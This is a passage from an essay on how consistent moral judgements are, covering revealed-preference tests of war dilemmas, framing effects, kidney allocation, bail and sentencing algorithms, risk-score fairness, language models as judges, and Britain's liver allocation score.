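### A test borrowed from economics

The researchers used the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases could all follow from one ranking of the goods. GARP assumes that people rank the option they pick at least as high as everything else on offer, and strictly above anything plainly worse than something on offer. A person violates the axiom if some of their choices put one option strictly above another and other choices imply the reverse.

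In two of the study's versions, for example, 7 million soldiers are at risk. Saving them all means killing 4 million civilians in one version and 2 million in the other.

| | Costly version | Cheap version | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Kills 4 million civilians | Kills none | Violated |
| Ben | Kills none | Kills 2 million civilians | Satisfied |

When saving the soldiers means sacrificing 4 million civilians, Anna saves the soldiers, so she must rank saving them at least as high as sparing 4 million civilians. Sparing 4 million is better than sparing 2 million, so she must also rank saving the soldiers above sparing 2 million. Yet when saving the soldiers means sacrificing only 2 million civilians, she spares the civilians, even though the number of soldiers is the same. No single ranking allows both choices. Ben changes his answer too, but his choices are consistent with one ranking,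 which puts sparing 4 million civilians first, saving 7 million soldiers second and sparing 2 million civilians third.

People contradict themselves more easily when they compromise. Suppose 2 million civilians and 7 million soldiers are at stake, and Carla kills 1 million civilians to save 3 million soldiers (the study rounded to whole millions). She could have killed all the civilians to save all 7 million soldiers, so she must prefer her compromise to saving 6 million soldiers and no civilians. In another version, with 3 million civilians and 6 million soldiers at stake, she kills all the civilians to save all the soldiers. But she could have spared 1 million civilians and saved 4 million soldiers, which is better than her earlier compromise because it saves 1 million more soldiers. She has therefore ranked saving 6 million soldiers and no civilians both below and above that compromise.

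Over 21 versions a person can commit up to 152 violations. These are the results for the original story, in which neither the civilians nor the soldiers were willing:

| Whose answers | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: purely random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer from a random participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
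| Simulated: a consistent participant with one answer changed | 39% | 76% | 1 |

In the other two stories, 77 and 78 per cent of participants had no violations. These percentages somewhat overstate how consistent people are, since anyone who gives the same extreme answer every time passes automatically. Participants who compromised faced a much harder test, and most of them still passed.

### Compromise and the contest between emotion and reason

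In 2012 Greene and Fiery Cushman added to the dual-process theory by suggesting that people experience their emotional aversion to harm as an absolute demand, which they cannot trade against other values. If so, people should choose one of two extremes. Those guided by the aversion should refuse to kill even the first million civilians, while those guided by controlled reasoning should favour killing all 4 million.

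On this view people would compromise only by accident, perhaps by misclicking. But those who compromised did so in 58 per cent of the versions that allowed it. Accidental compromises should also make people's answers contradict each other. To test this, the researchers compared real participants with simulated ones who compromised equally often, but at random, and otherwise gave consistent extreme answers. Among those with six or seven compromises, where it is hardest to stay consistent by luck, 90 per cent of the real participants had seven or fewer violations of consistency, against 27 per cent of the simulated ones.

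Greene replied that his theory does not rule out compromise, and cited earlier work on how the brain integrates emotional aversion with an assessment of consequences. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, object that this work does not specify how many civilians a person would sacrifice, so it cannot explain why the compromises are consistent. They have good evidence against an absolute prohibition but less against a looser theory in which emotional aversion and concern for numbers each carry some weight, because a person who combined the two in a stable way would also pass the test.

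Guzmán and colleagues also conclude that the weighing must be unconscious, because avoiding contradictions by deliberate reasoning would require keeping track of up to 435 comparisons between options. But a person could decide to sacrifice half the civilians every time. Apart from rounding, this rule never violates the axiom, and following it doesn't require remembering earlier answers. Not everyone can have done this, since the average answer changed with the number of soldiers each death saved, but it shows that a person can pass the test by following a rule of thumb instead of a feeling.

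### Do people respond to the number of victims?

Critics of intuition often say that people ignore numbers, so that a disaster killing a million feels no worse than one killing a thousand. Participants in the war study did respond to the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed, even in the six versions that forced them to choose an extreme. They responded much less to the size of the disaster. At any given ratio of soldiers saved to civilians killed, they wanted to save about the same proportion of soldiers whether few or many were at risk.

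That isn't obviously a mistake, because a strict utilitarian would also give the same answer at every scale. It is more worrying for defenders of intuition that 367 people, about a fifth of the sample, gave the same extreme answer in all 42 judgements. Some may have held a principle that makes the numbers irrelevant, and others may not have paid attention to the numbers. The design made the numbers easy to notice, since people saw one version after another with little else changed. Someone who reads about a single famine has nothing to compare it with, and may be far less sensitive to the death toll.

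### Order and wording

The war study kept the form of the question fixed. Other researchers have changed the form while keeping the facts the same, and they found people's judgments less consistent. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six experiments with 719 people, which found that which of two acts people judge more moral can depend on how the experimenter asks. GARP forbids this kind of reversal.

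The order of the questions also affects people's answers, even among specialists. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of dilemmas to professional philosophers and to comparison groups. People were more likely to judge the switch and footbridge cases alike if they saw the footbridge first. The philosophers were affected about as much as everyone else, and the order also influenced which principles they accepted afterwards. Among philosophers who first saw cases of harm as a side effect, 62 per cent agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who first saw cases of harm as a means. These results make it harder to treat the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, as Ross does.

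In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers tried to get rid of the effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This made no difference. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these dilemmas, or said they already had a stable opinion, did no better.

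That study also tested the effect of wording, using a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. In the original, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. Tversky and Kahneman found that 72 per cent of participants chose the certain programme. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people will die, only 22 per cent chose it.

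### How many judgements flip

A gap like that shows that wording matters, but not how often it would change a given person's answer. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, proposed estimating this from the size of the gap. If 90 per cent of people call an act right under one wording and 20 per cent do under another, a person picked at random has a 70 per cent chance of being someone whose answer depends on the wording. She applied this method to a range of published experiments on order and wording, leaving out the comparisons that found no effect, and estimated that on average about 80 per cent of judgements would have stayed the same.

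The average covers large differences between cases. In one experiment included in it, by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), 94 per cent of people accepted hitting the switch when they saw that case first, but 78 per cent did when they saw the footbridge case first. Approval of pushing the stranger barely changed with the order, at 46 and 48 per cent. The refusal to push, which Greene distrusts, is one of the more stable intuitions in this literature.

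However, her method can undercount the people whose answers change with the wording. Say 60 out of 100 people would approve of an act under one wording and 40 under the other. Perhaps only 20 people switched, but all 100 did if the 60 who approved under the first wording would disapprove under the second and the other 40 would do the opposite. Most experiments show each person only one wording, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to test the same people under both.

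*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 109 articles with 49,564 participants. The articles compared positive wordings such as "lives saved" with negative ones such as "lives lost". The average effect was half a standard deviation, which is a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the two wordings on a question that would otherwise split people evenly. But journals tend to publish striking results, and small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22 of a standard deviation, or roughly 10 points.

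Some philosophers reply that the two wordings aren't equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, for example, and would then have a good reason to prefer that option. They have to argue this case by case, and it doesn't justify answers that change with the order of the questions, because the order adds no information about the acts.

### The same kidney patients on different days

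People may also change their minds when the question stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Between 8 and 20 per cent reversed their answer on whether the agent should sacrifice some people to save others.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran a similar experiment about kidney allocation, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. Six pairs recurred, with the patients sometimes in swapped positions and the facts about them in a different order. In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had one elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years,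 had waited three years and had no dependants. They also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work.

The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer, so someone answering by coin toss would still score a little over 50 per cent. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, stability was above 99 per cent for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed and between 86 and 88 per cent for the three controversial pairs. If someone chooses the first patient 86 per cent of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time for each of the six pairs.

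People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. Most of the pairs they wavered on were close calls. The researchers used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, and answers were less stable when the two patients' total scores under those weights were nearly equal. Some people may have been indifferent between the patients, which would make their changing answers less of a contradiction.

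The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the roughly 73 per cent for models of different people. More than half of the apparent disagreement within a person could come from the modelling, because even models trained on answers generated from a perfectly rigid rule agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs.

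People sometimes change their answers because they have reconsidered them. In interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants, when asked for their reasons, changed their view on whether a patient's dependants should matter. A method that treats every changed answer as random error would average out these reconsidered answers.

### From consistency to correctness

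When a verdict flips with the wording, at least one of the two answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which. If 20 per cent of verdicts flip, then at least 10 per cent of all the answers are wrong. The true figure may be much higher, because verdicts that never flip can also be wrong.

How much error to tolerate is a moral question. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80 per cent stability is good enough for people to trust an intuition until they have a reason to doubt it. She was answering the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose example of a clearly unjustified belief had a 45 per cent chance of being false. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reply that a smaller chance of error may be too much when mistakes have serious consequences. Their stricter standard seems right for choosing between two kidney patients. A doctor whose verdict on a close case would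 differ on one day in seven has good reason to look for support beyond intuition.

Passing a consistency test proves much less than failing one. Someone who kills every civilian in all 21 war scenarios satisfies GARP, and so does someone who spares them all, even though they disagree in every scenario. An algorithm that always picks the option with the highest score on a fixed formula also satisfies GARP, provided the formula counts every extra life saved as an improvement. The formula could value a soldier's life at a thousandth of a civilian's, or the other way round. Almost any formula, even a monstrous one, would therefore do better on this test than the 29 per cent of people who contradicted themselves at least once in the original war story.

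Designers who want better weights often take them from people's choices, but unstable choices make this difficult. Clear cases reveal little about how someone trades years of life against time on the waiting list, because almost any plausible weights give the same answer. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a model has to learn the trade-off from close cases, where people's answers change from day to day.

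## Bail and sentencing: judges compared with formulas

Researchers can check some court decisions against what happens later, which they can't do for the choice of which patient gets a kidney. A judge who sets bail or a board that grants parole has to predict what a person will do. Researchers have compared experts with formulas at this kind of prediction for about a century, and their work provides some of the best evidence for calculation.

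### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled. He scored each man on 21 facts, such as whether he had worked regularly, and gave one point for every fact in the man's favour. Of the men with the most points, 1.5 per cent broke their parole, compared with 76 per cent of those with the fewest.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared experts' own judgments (clinical prediction) with the results of a fixed formula (statistical prediction). The tasks included predicting who would break parole, succeed in training or recover from mental illness. In nearly every study, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

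Later reviews found the same pattern. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues put the average gain in accuracy at 13 per cent.

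Formulas outperform people partly because they are consistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinical psychologists. The formula usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologist it was fitted to, because it applied that psychologist's own weighting of the evidence the same way every time.

Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. If the formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the expert learns that he has just broken his leg, the expert should ignore the prediction because the formula doesn't account for broken legs. This example illustrates the argument from information. But experts tend to find such exceptions too often. Grove's team found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they had information from an interview, even though an interview should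 help them notice what a formula leaves out.

### Bail in New York

A judge deciding bail has a few minutes to choose between releasing a defendant, who may disappear or commit a crime, and jailing someone who has not been convicted. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju et al., 2018) tested how well judges predicted that risk.

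The researchers had records of about 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Judges released roughly 74 per cent of them, and about 15 per cent of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm on part of the data to predict missed court dates from each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

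Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges jail people who look dangerous in the courtroom, released defendants may be safer than jailed defendants with the same record. An algorithm trained on released defendants would then underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100. The researchers know how all 90 of the lenient judge's defendants behaved, so they can remove the 10 the algorithm rates riskiest and compare the missed court dates of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80. This comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants, which was roughly true because court schedules determined which judge each defendant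 faced. Starting from the lenient judges' releases, the algorithm could match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates by jailing about half as many additional people.

This method can only add people to jail, so to estimate what would happen if the algorithm decided every case, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the city could use the algorithm to cut missed court dates by 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or to jail 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Substantial gains remained when the researchers assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

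Judges made their worst mistakes with the defendants who had the highest predicted risk. They released almost half of the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released missed a court date. The researchers also repeated Goldberg's method with a model that predicted each release decision from the judges' own past decisions. This model outperformed the judges too, so whatever else the judges noticed in the courtroom seems to have made their predictions worse overall.

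Judges may have aims besides getting people to court. The algorithm also reduced arrests for violent crime, and the researchers could make it jail a smaller share of black and Hispanic defendants while keeping most of its advantage. But they could not test every aim. For example, a judge who releases a risky defendant with small children at home may have predicted the risk correctly and released her for the children's sake.

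### Noise in sentencing

Sentencing depends less on prediction than bail does, and no later event shows what sentence a person deserved. But researchers can measure how much judges disagree. In 1974, 50 federal judges from the north-eastern United States read the same 20 case files and proposed sentences. For one extortionist, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine.

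In a larger study from 1981, 208 federal judges sentenced the offenders in 16 invented cases. All the judges agreed on whether to impose prison in only three of the cases. The average sentence was seven years. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the study to separate two kinds of scatter. Some judges were harsher than others overall, and judges also differed in which cases they treated harshly. Each kind of scatter had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. Independent sources of scatter combine by their squares, so the total is √(2.4² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 years. Two judges picked at random would differ by 3.8 years on average over the same offender.

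Every judge read the same facts, so if one gives a thief two years and another gives him six, at most one of them has responded correctly. This is true even if, as a defender of intuition might say, judges who treat particular cases harshly are responding to something in those cases.

Congress responded to such findings in 1984 by setting up a commission, which turned sentencing into something close to a formula. A grid gave judges a narrow range of months for each sentence, based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith later estimated that the typical gap between two judges fell from 17 per cent of the average sentence to 11 per cent. Many judges hated the grid because it left them little room to consider an offender's background or family. The Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005.

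The most famous evidence of noise is also the least reliable. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The share of prisoners who won their requests started each session at about 65 per cent, fell almost to zero, and returned to about 65 per cent after the judges stopped to eat. Many people concluded that judges deny parole more often when they are hungry.

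Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish with one prison before taking a break, and left prisoners without lawyers until last. Those prisoners lose more often at any time of day. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern persisted when they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones about 5.2. If a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce much of the drop without any change in how judges decided. Hunger may still have some effect, but the sentencing studies are better evidence against judicial intuition because everyone in them judged identical files.

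### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every way

A formula gives identical files the same score, but it can still distribute its mistakes unfairly. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants in a Florida county who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same risk of rearrest for both races, and both claims were broadly right.

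Take two groups of 100 people. The police will rearrest 50 people in Group A and 30 in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 75, of whom 45 are rearrested | 25, of whom 15 are rearrested |
| Rated low risk | 25, of whom 5 are rearrested | 75, of whom 15 are rearrested |
| Rearrest rate among high-risk people | 60% | 60% |
| Rearrest rate among low-risk people | 20% | 20% |
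| False alarms: people not rearrested but rated high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Misses: people rearrested but rated low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

This score is calibrated, meaning that a given rating corresponds to the same risk in both groups. But among people who will stay out of trouble, those in Group A are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in Group B.

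Better programming cannot remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group who are rearrested, *v* the share of high-risk people who are rearrested, and *m* the miss rate. The score correctly flags a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false ones. Dividing the false flags by the people who are not rearrested, 1 − *p*, gives

false alarm rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*).

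For Group A this is 1 × ⅔ × 0.9, or 60 per cent. If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must differ too, unless the score never raises a false alarm or never flags a future offender. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar one for scores with many levels.

A designer could equalise the error rates instead. Suppose the score has a 30 per cent false alarm rate and a 30 per cent miss rate in both groups. In Group A it now flags 35 people who will be rearrested and 15 who will not, so 70 per cent of those rated high-risk will be rearrested. In Group B it flags 21 of each, so only 50 per cent will be. A judge who jails everyone rated high-risk therefore jails members of Group B on weaker grounds.

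Calibration matters if people who pose the same risk should get the same treatment. Equal false alarm rates matter if the main wrong is jailing people who would have done no harm, and no group should suffer that wrong more than others. These are moral positions, and more data cannot settle which is right. The data may also be misleading, because the score predicts arrests, and police arrest a larger share of offenders in neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily.

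Choosing a cut-off is a moral decision too. If a court jails everyone with at least a 25 per cent risk of missing a court date, then of every four defendants right at the cut-off, it will jail three who would have turned up. A formula can estimate that risk far better than most judges, but somebody still has to decide whether preventing one missed appearance justifies jailing those three people.

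### Sympathy and precedent

Bail formulas only predict, but a language model can be given a whole case and asked for a reasoned ruling. The best-known test of this builds on an experiment in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), in which 32 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a real war crimes appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied whether an earlier decision supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, though his personal qualities were legally irrelevant to the appeal.

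Precedent had no detectable effect, though law professors had expected it to matter more. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and reflected none of this. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the same case and found that the students, unlike the judges, followed precedent and were not swayed by the defendant.

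Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its responses were like the students'. Posner and Saran also asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

A sequel, *Silicon Formalism*, used GPT-5 in an experiment that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had run with 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Some worked under a firm rule and others under a looser standard that left room for discretion. The judges followed the law only weakly, if at all. GPT-5 applied it correctly every time, even under the looser standard.

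The human results are less clear-cut than this contrast suggests. With 32 judges, a 45-point gap amounts to about seven rulings, and Klerman and Spamann found no sign of a sympathy effect in the car accident case. Precedent's weak effect seems more general. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) ran a version of the war crimes case with 299 judges in seven countries and again found no clear effect of precedent.

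Language models are not consistent in every respect either. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked how likely it was that the defendant was guilty. Each case had one part suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. Swapping the order of these parts changed the ratings, as it had for the Polish judges, lawyers and laypeople who read the same cases. The effect was smaller in GPT-5.2, but telling the models to deliberate carefully did not reliably remove it.

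### Is sympathy a bias or a source of equity?

In the comparison of judges with students, sympathy counts as a bias. On this reading, the judges in the experiment let sympathy affect their decisions, which judges swear not to do. The 45-point gap may mean that they showed mercy to the likeable defendant, but it may also mean that they upheld the other defendant's conviction because they disliked him, which few people would call equity.

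Posner, by contrast, told an audience in April 2026 that rigid application of the law is typical of students, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, treats departures from strict rules as an essential part of judging. Claude wrote that a strict model might be valuable where emotion could cloud judgement, but Posner and Saran added that they doubted there were many such cases.

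The idea behind this reading goes back to Aristotle, who argued that laws have to be general and so will sometimes go wrong in cases their makers did not foresee. Equity is the correction a judge makes in such cases. For example, prosecutors have charged teenagers under child pornography laws for sending naked pictures of themselves to a boyfriend or girlfriend. A judge who is appalled at branding such a teenager a sex offender has noticed that the law exists to protect that teenager.

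That judge could write the reason into the ruling, and an appeal court could examine it. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote nothing about the defendant's character. They may have been discreet, but people who think they have a good reason to depart from the law usually want to state it, so the judges' silence makes the charge of bias more plausible in this case. The experiment doesn't show that sympathy is always a bias, or how GPT-4o would treat the teenager, because it did not include a law that plainly produced an injustice.

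Posner's comparison with students is also weaker than it sounds. Judges have more experience than students, but they also have secure jobs and nobody grades them on their use of precedent, so they may depart from the law because they are wiser or because they can do so without penalty.

Posner also objects to AI judges because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The same was apparently true of the human judges. Still, he would rather have a person settle the closest cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

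### What happens when judges can override the score

Most courts that use risk scores leave the decision with the judge, in the hope that the judge will notice relevant facts the score misses. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from the state in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations attached to the scores, they would have released about 90 per cent of defendants immediately without requiring money, but they did so for only 29 per cent. Releases rose a little after the change, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits.

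Judges who often override a score may still be right to do so. Economists tested this in a large American city's bail system by comparing each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same number of people. This comparison doesn't count a judge's general leniency against her, and if she uses relevant information the algorithm lacks, fewer of the people she releases should get into trouble. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that it lacked, and to react less to recent dramatic events.

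A few judges add useful information when they override the formula's prediction, but most would have done better to follow it. A court could try to identify the judges who override well, though it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

Judges sometimes override a score for reasons other than prediction. Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain non-violent crimes. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. However, reoffending did not clearly fall, partly because judges were lenient with young offenders. Youth raised their scores because it is among the best predictors of further crime, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy, since the young are less to blame for what they do.

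These overrides are errors if the only aim is to prevent crime, but if a sentence should also reflect blame, the judges were correcting a formula that measured the wrong thing. A programmer could write leniency for the young into the formula, so that every young offender received it, instead of only those assigned a merciful judge. But the programmer would first need to know that judges valued this leniency, which only their overrides revealed.

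Scores can protect judges from blame as well as inform them. Research on Kentucky suggests that a recommendation to release made judges more lenient in borderline cases, partly because they would be blamed less if the defendant went on to commit a crime.

### Who bears the weight of the decision

For the philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), accuracy is not the only thing a defendant is owed. She argues that handing a sentence over to a machine can degrade the defendant even if the machine always reaches the conclusion that human experts would. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

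1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect, which is the respect owed to a person simply for being a moral agent.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a moral agent to endorse the decision for that particular person, aware of what it will mean for them.
3. This is especially true of judges and doctors, whose roles give them duties to the people in front of them.
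4. An AI system can produce a verdict, but it cannot take responsibility for one or share a human being's vulnerability.
5. So a defendant sentenced by an AI system lacks something they were owed, even if the sentence is correct.

Susienka wants someone to blame if things go wrong, but she also thinks that a person who sends another to prison for life should feel what they are doing, and that we would worry about a judge who felt nothing. She objects to being judged by statistics: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me."

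One reply is that a judge produces only outcomes and the reasons for them, so a machine that produced the same ones could replace the judge without loss. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* identifies this as an assumption behind much writing on AI and law. The reply does not answer Susienka, who denies that outcomes and reasons are all a defendant is owed. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, raises a separate concern, that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's rulings would do so through correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. Such a system might lack what this report calls moral competence, however good its answers were.

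A better reply is that human judges also jail people by mistake. If the New York estimates are even half right, judges jailed thousands of defendants who could safely have gone home. It is hard to see how a judge shows these defendants respect by feeling the seriousness of a decision that a more careful method would have got right. Trying to be accurate about someone is also a way of taking them seriously. A human decision does not guarantee recognition either, since a bail hearing may last only a few minutes. And a judge who senses that a defendant is dangerous is also relying on what similar people did in the past, but from memory, which is less reliable than the data behind a formula.

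Susienka grants that an AI decision might sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might reasonably prefer one. She claims that something is lost even then. The reply does not refute that claim, but it shows that the loss has to be weighed against the harm of worse decisions, which also falls on defendants.

The obvious compromise is to have a formula estimate the risk and a judge make the decision and take responsibility for it. Susienka doubts that this would work, because she expects judges to approve the machine's results without question while taking the blame for them. Kentucky's judges did not do this, and for bail the greater danger seems to be that judges override the formula too often and make poor decisions when they do. Her worry may be more justified for language models, which give the judge a finished ruling with persuasive reasons.

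Her argument also has more force for sentencing than for bail. A bail decision is mostly a forecast about someone who is still presumed innocent, and that person's main interest is in the forecast being right. A sentence expresses blame and how seriously the community takes the wrong, which a risk score does not. Susienka thinks citizens, as well as the defendant, lose dignity when they stop taking responsibility for whom they punish. A defendant who prefers a machine could waive their own interest in having a human judge, but not the interest of other citizens.

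## Kidneys and livers: allocation by score

A bail formula estimates a risk, and a judge makes the decision. Formulas often have more influence in organ allocation, because they rank the patients and the organ goes to whoever ranks first. Britain has ranked liver patients by formula since 2018. Researchers have also derived rankings of kidney patients from the public's choices and tested whether language models choose the same patients as people.

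### How the liver score works

Until 2018, a donated liver in Britain went first to the local transplant centre. According to a presentation to staff by NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, the centre looked for a patient with a suitable blood group and body size and gave priority to the sickest. Doctors already had a simple formula that estimated the severity of liver disease from blood tests, so they weren't relying on intuition alone. The 2018 reform replaced that formula and local judgement with a longer formula and a national list.

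Under the new National Liver Offering Scheme, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for most adults on the list whenever a liver becomes available:

score = expected years alive with this liver − expected years alive without a transplant.

Both figures count only the next five years. In its allocation policy, NHS Blood and Transplant describes the difference as combining a patient's need with the use they would get from the liver. Someone who would live for years without a transplant has less need, and someone who would die soon even with a new liver would get little use from it, so both score low. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, which statisticians weighted by analysing earlier patients' outcomes.

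The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The patient's doctors can turn it down, and one patient received 34 offers, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. But doctors cannot move a patient up the list. The score covers only livers from donors declared brain-dead. If a donor was declared dead because their heart had stopped, a transplant centre still chooses the recipient. These livers account for about a quarter of transplants since the scheme began.

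### Two patients and a five-year limit

About 85 per cent of recipients survive for five years after a transplant. If the deaths were spread evenly over that time, the average recipient would live for 5 × (1 + 0.85) ÷ 2, or about 4.6 of the five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, put the figure at about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. Suppose David and Priya both need the same liver:

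| Expected years alive | David, aged 62 | Priya, aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with the liver | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Next five years, without a transplant | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Score** | **3.0** | **2.0** |
| Whole life, with the liver | 14 | 36 |
| Whole life, without a transplant | 2 | 3 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **12** | **33** |

David gets the liver, although Priya would gain almost three times as many years from it. The first row hardly varies between patients, so the score is roughly 4.5 minus the years a patient would live without a transplant. It therefore mostly ranks people by how soon they would die without one. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, since the designers had promoted the score as an improvement on the old system because it took survival after the transplant into account.

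The model correctly predicts that younger people tend to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their scores. But the score doesn't count the decades of life a young patient has after the fifth year. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The five-year limit alone doesn't imply this, since Priya would overtake David if the model predicted that she would live only a year without a transplant. His claim would hold if the model almost never predicts such short survival for a young patient.

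The designers chose five years because they had no data beyond that. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would leave out most of what younger patients stood to gain.

Narayanan and colleagues think that what a formula predicts usually matters more for fairness than which facts go into it. Removing age from the formula would stop it from lowering Priya's score for being young, but it would still not count her life after 35. This weakens one premise of the argument from consistency, that designers can avoid unfairness by leaving out the features that should not count.

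### Is it wrong to put David first?

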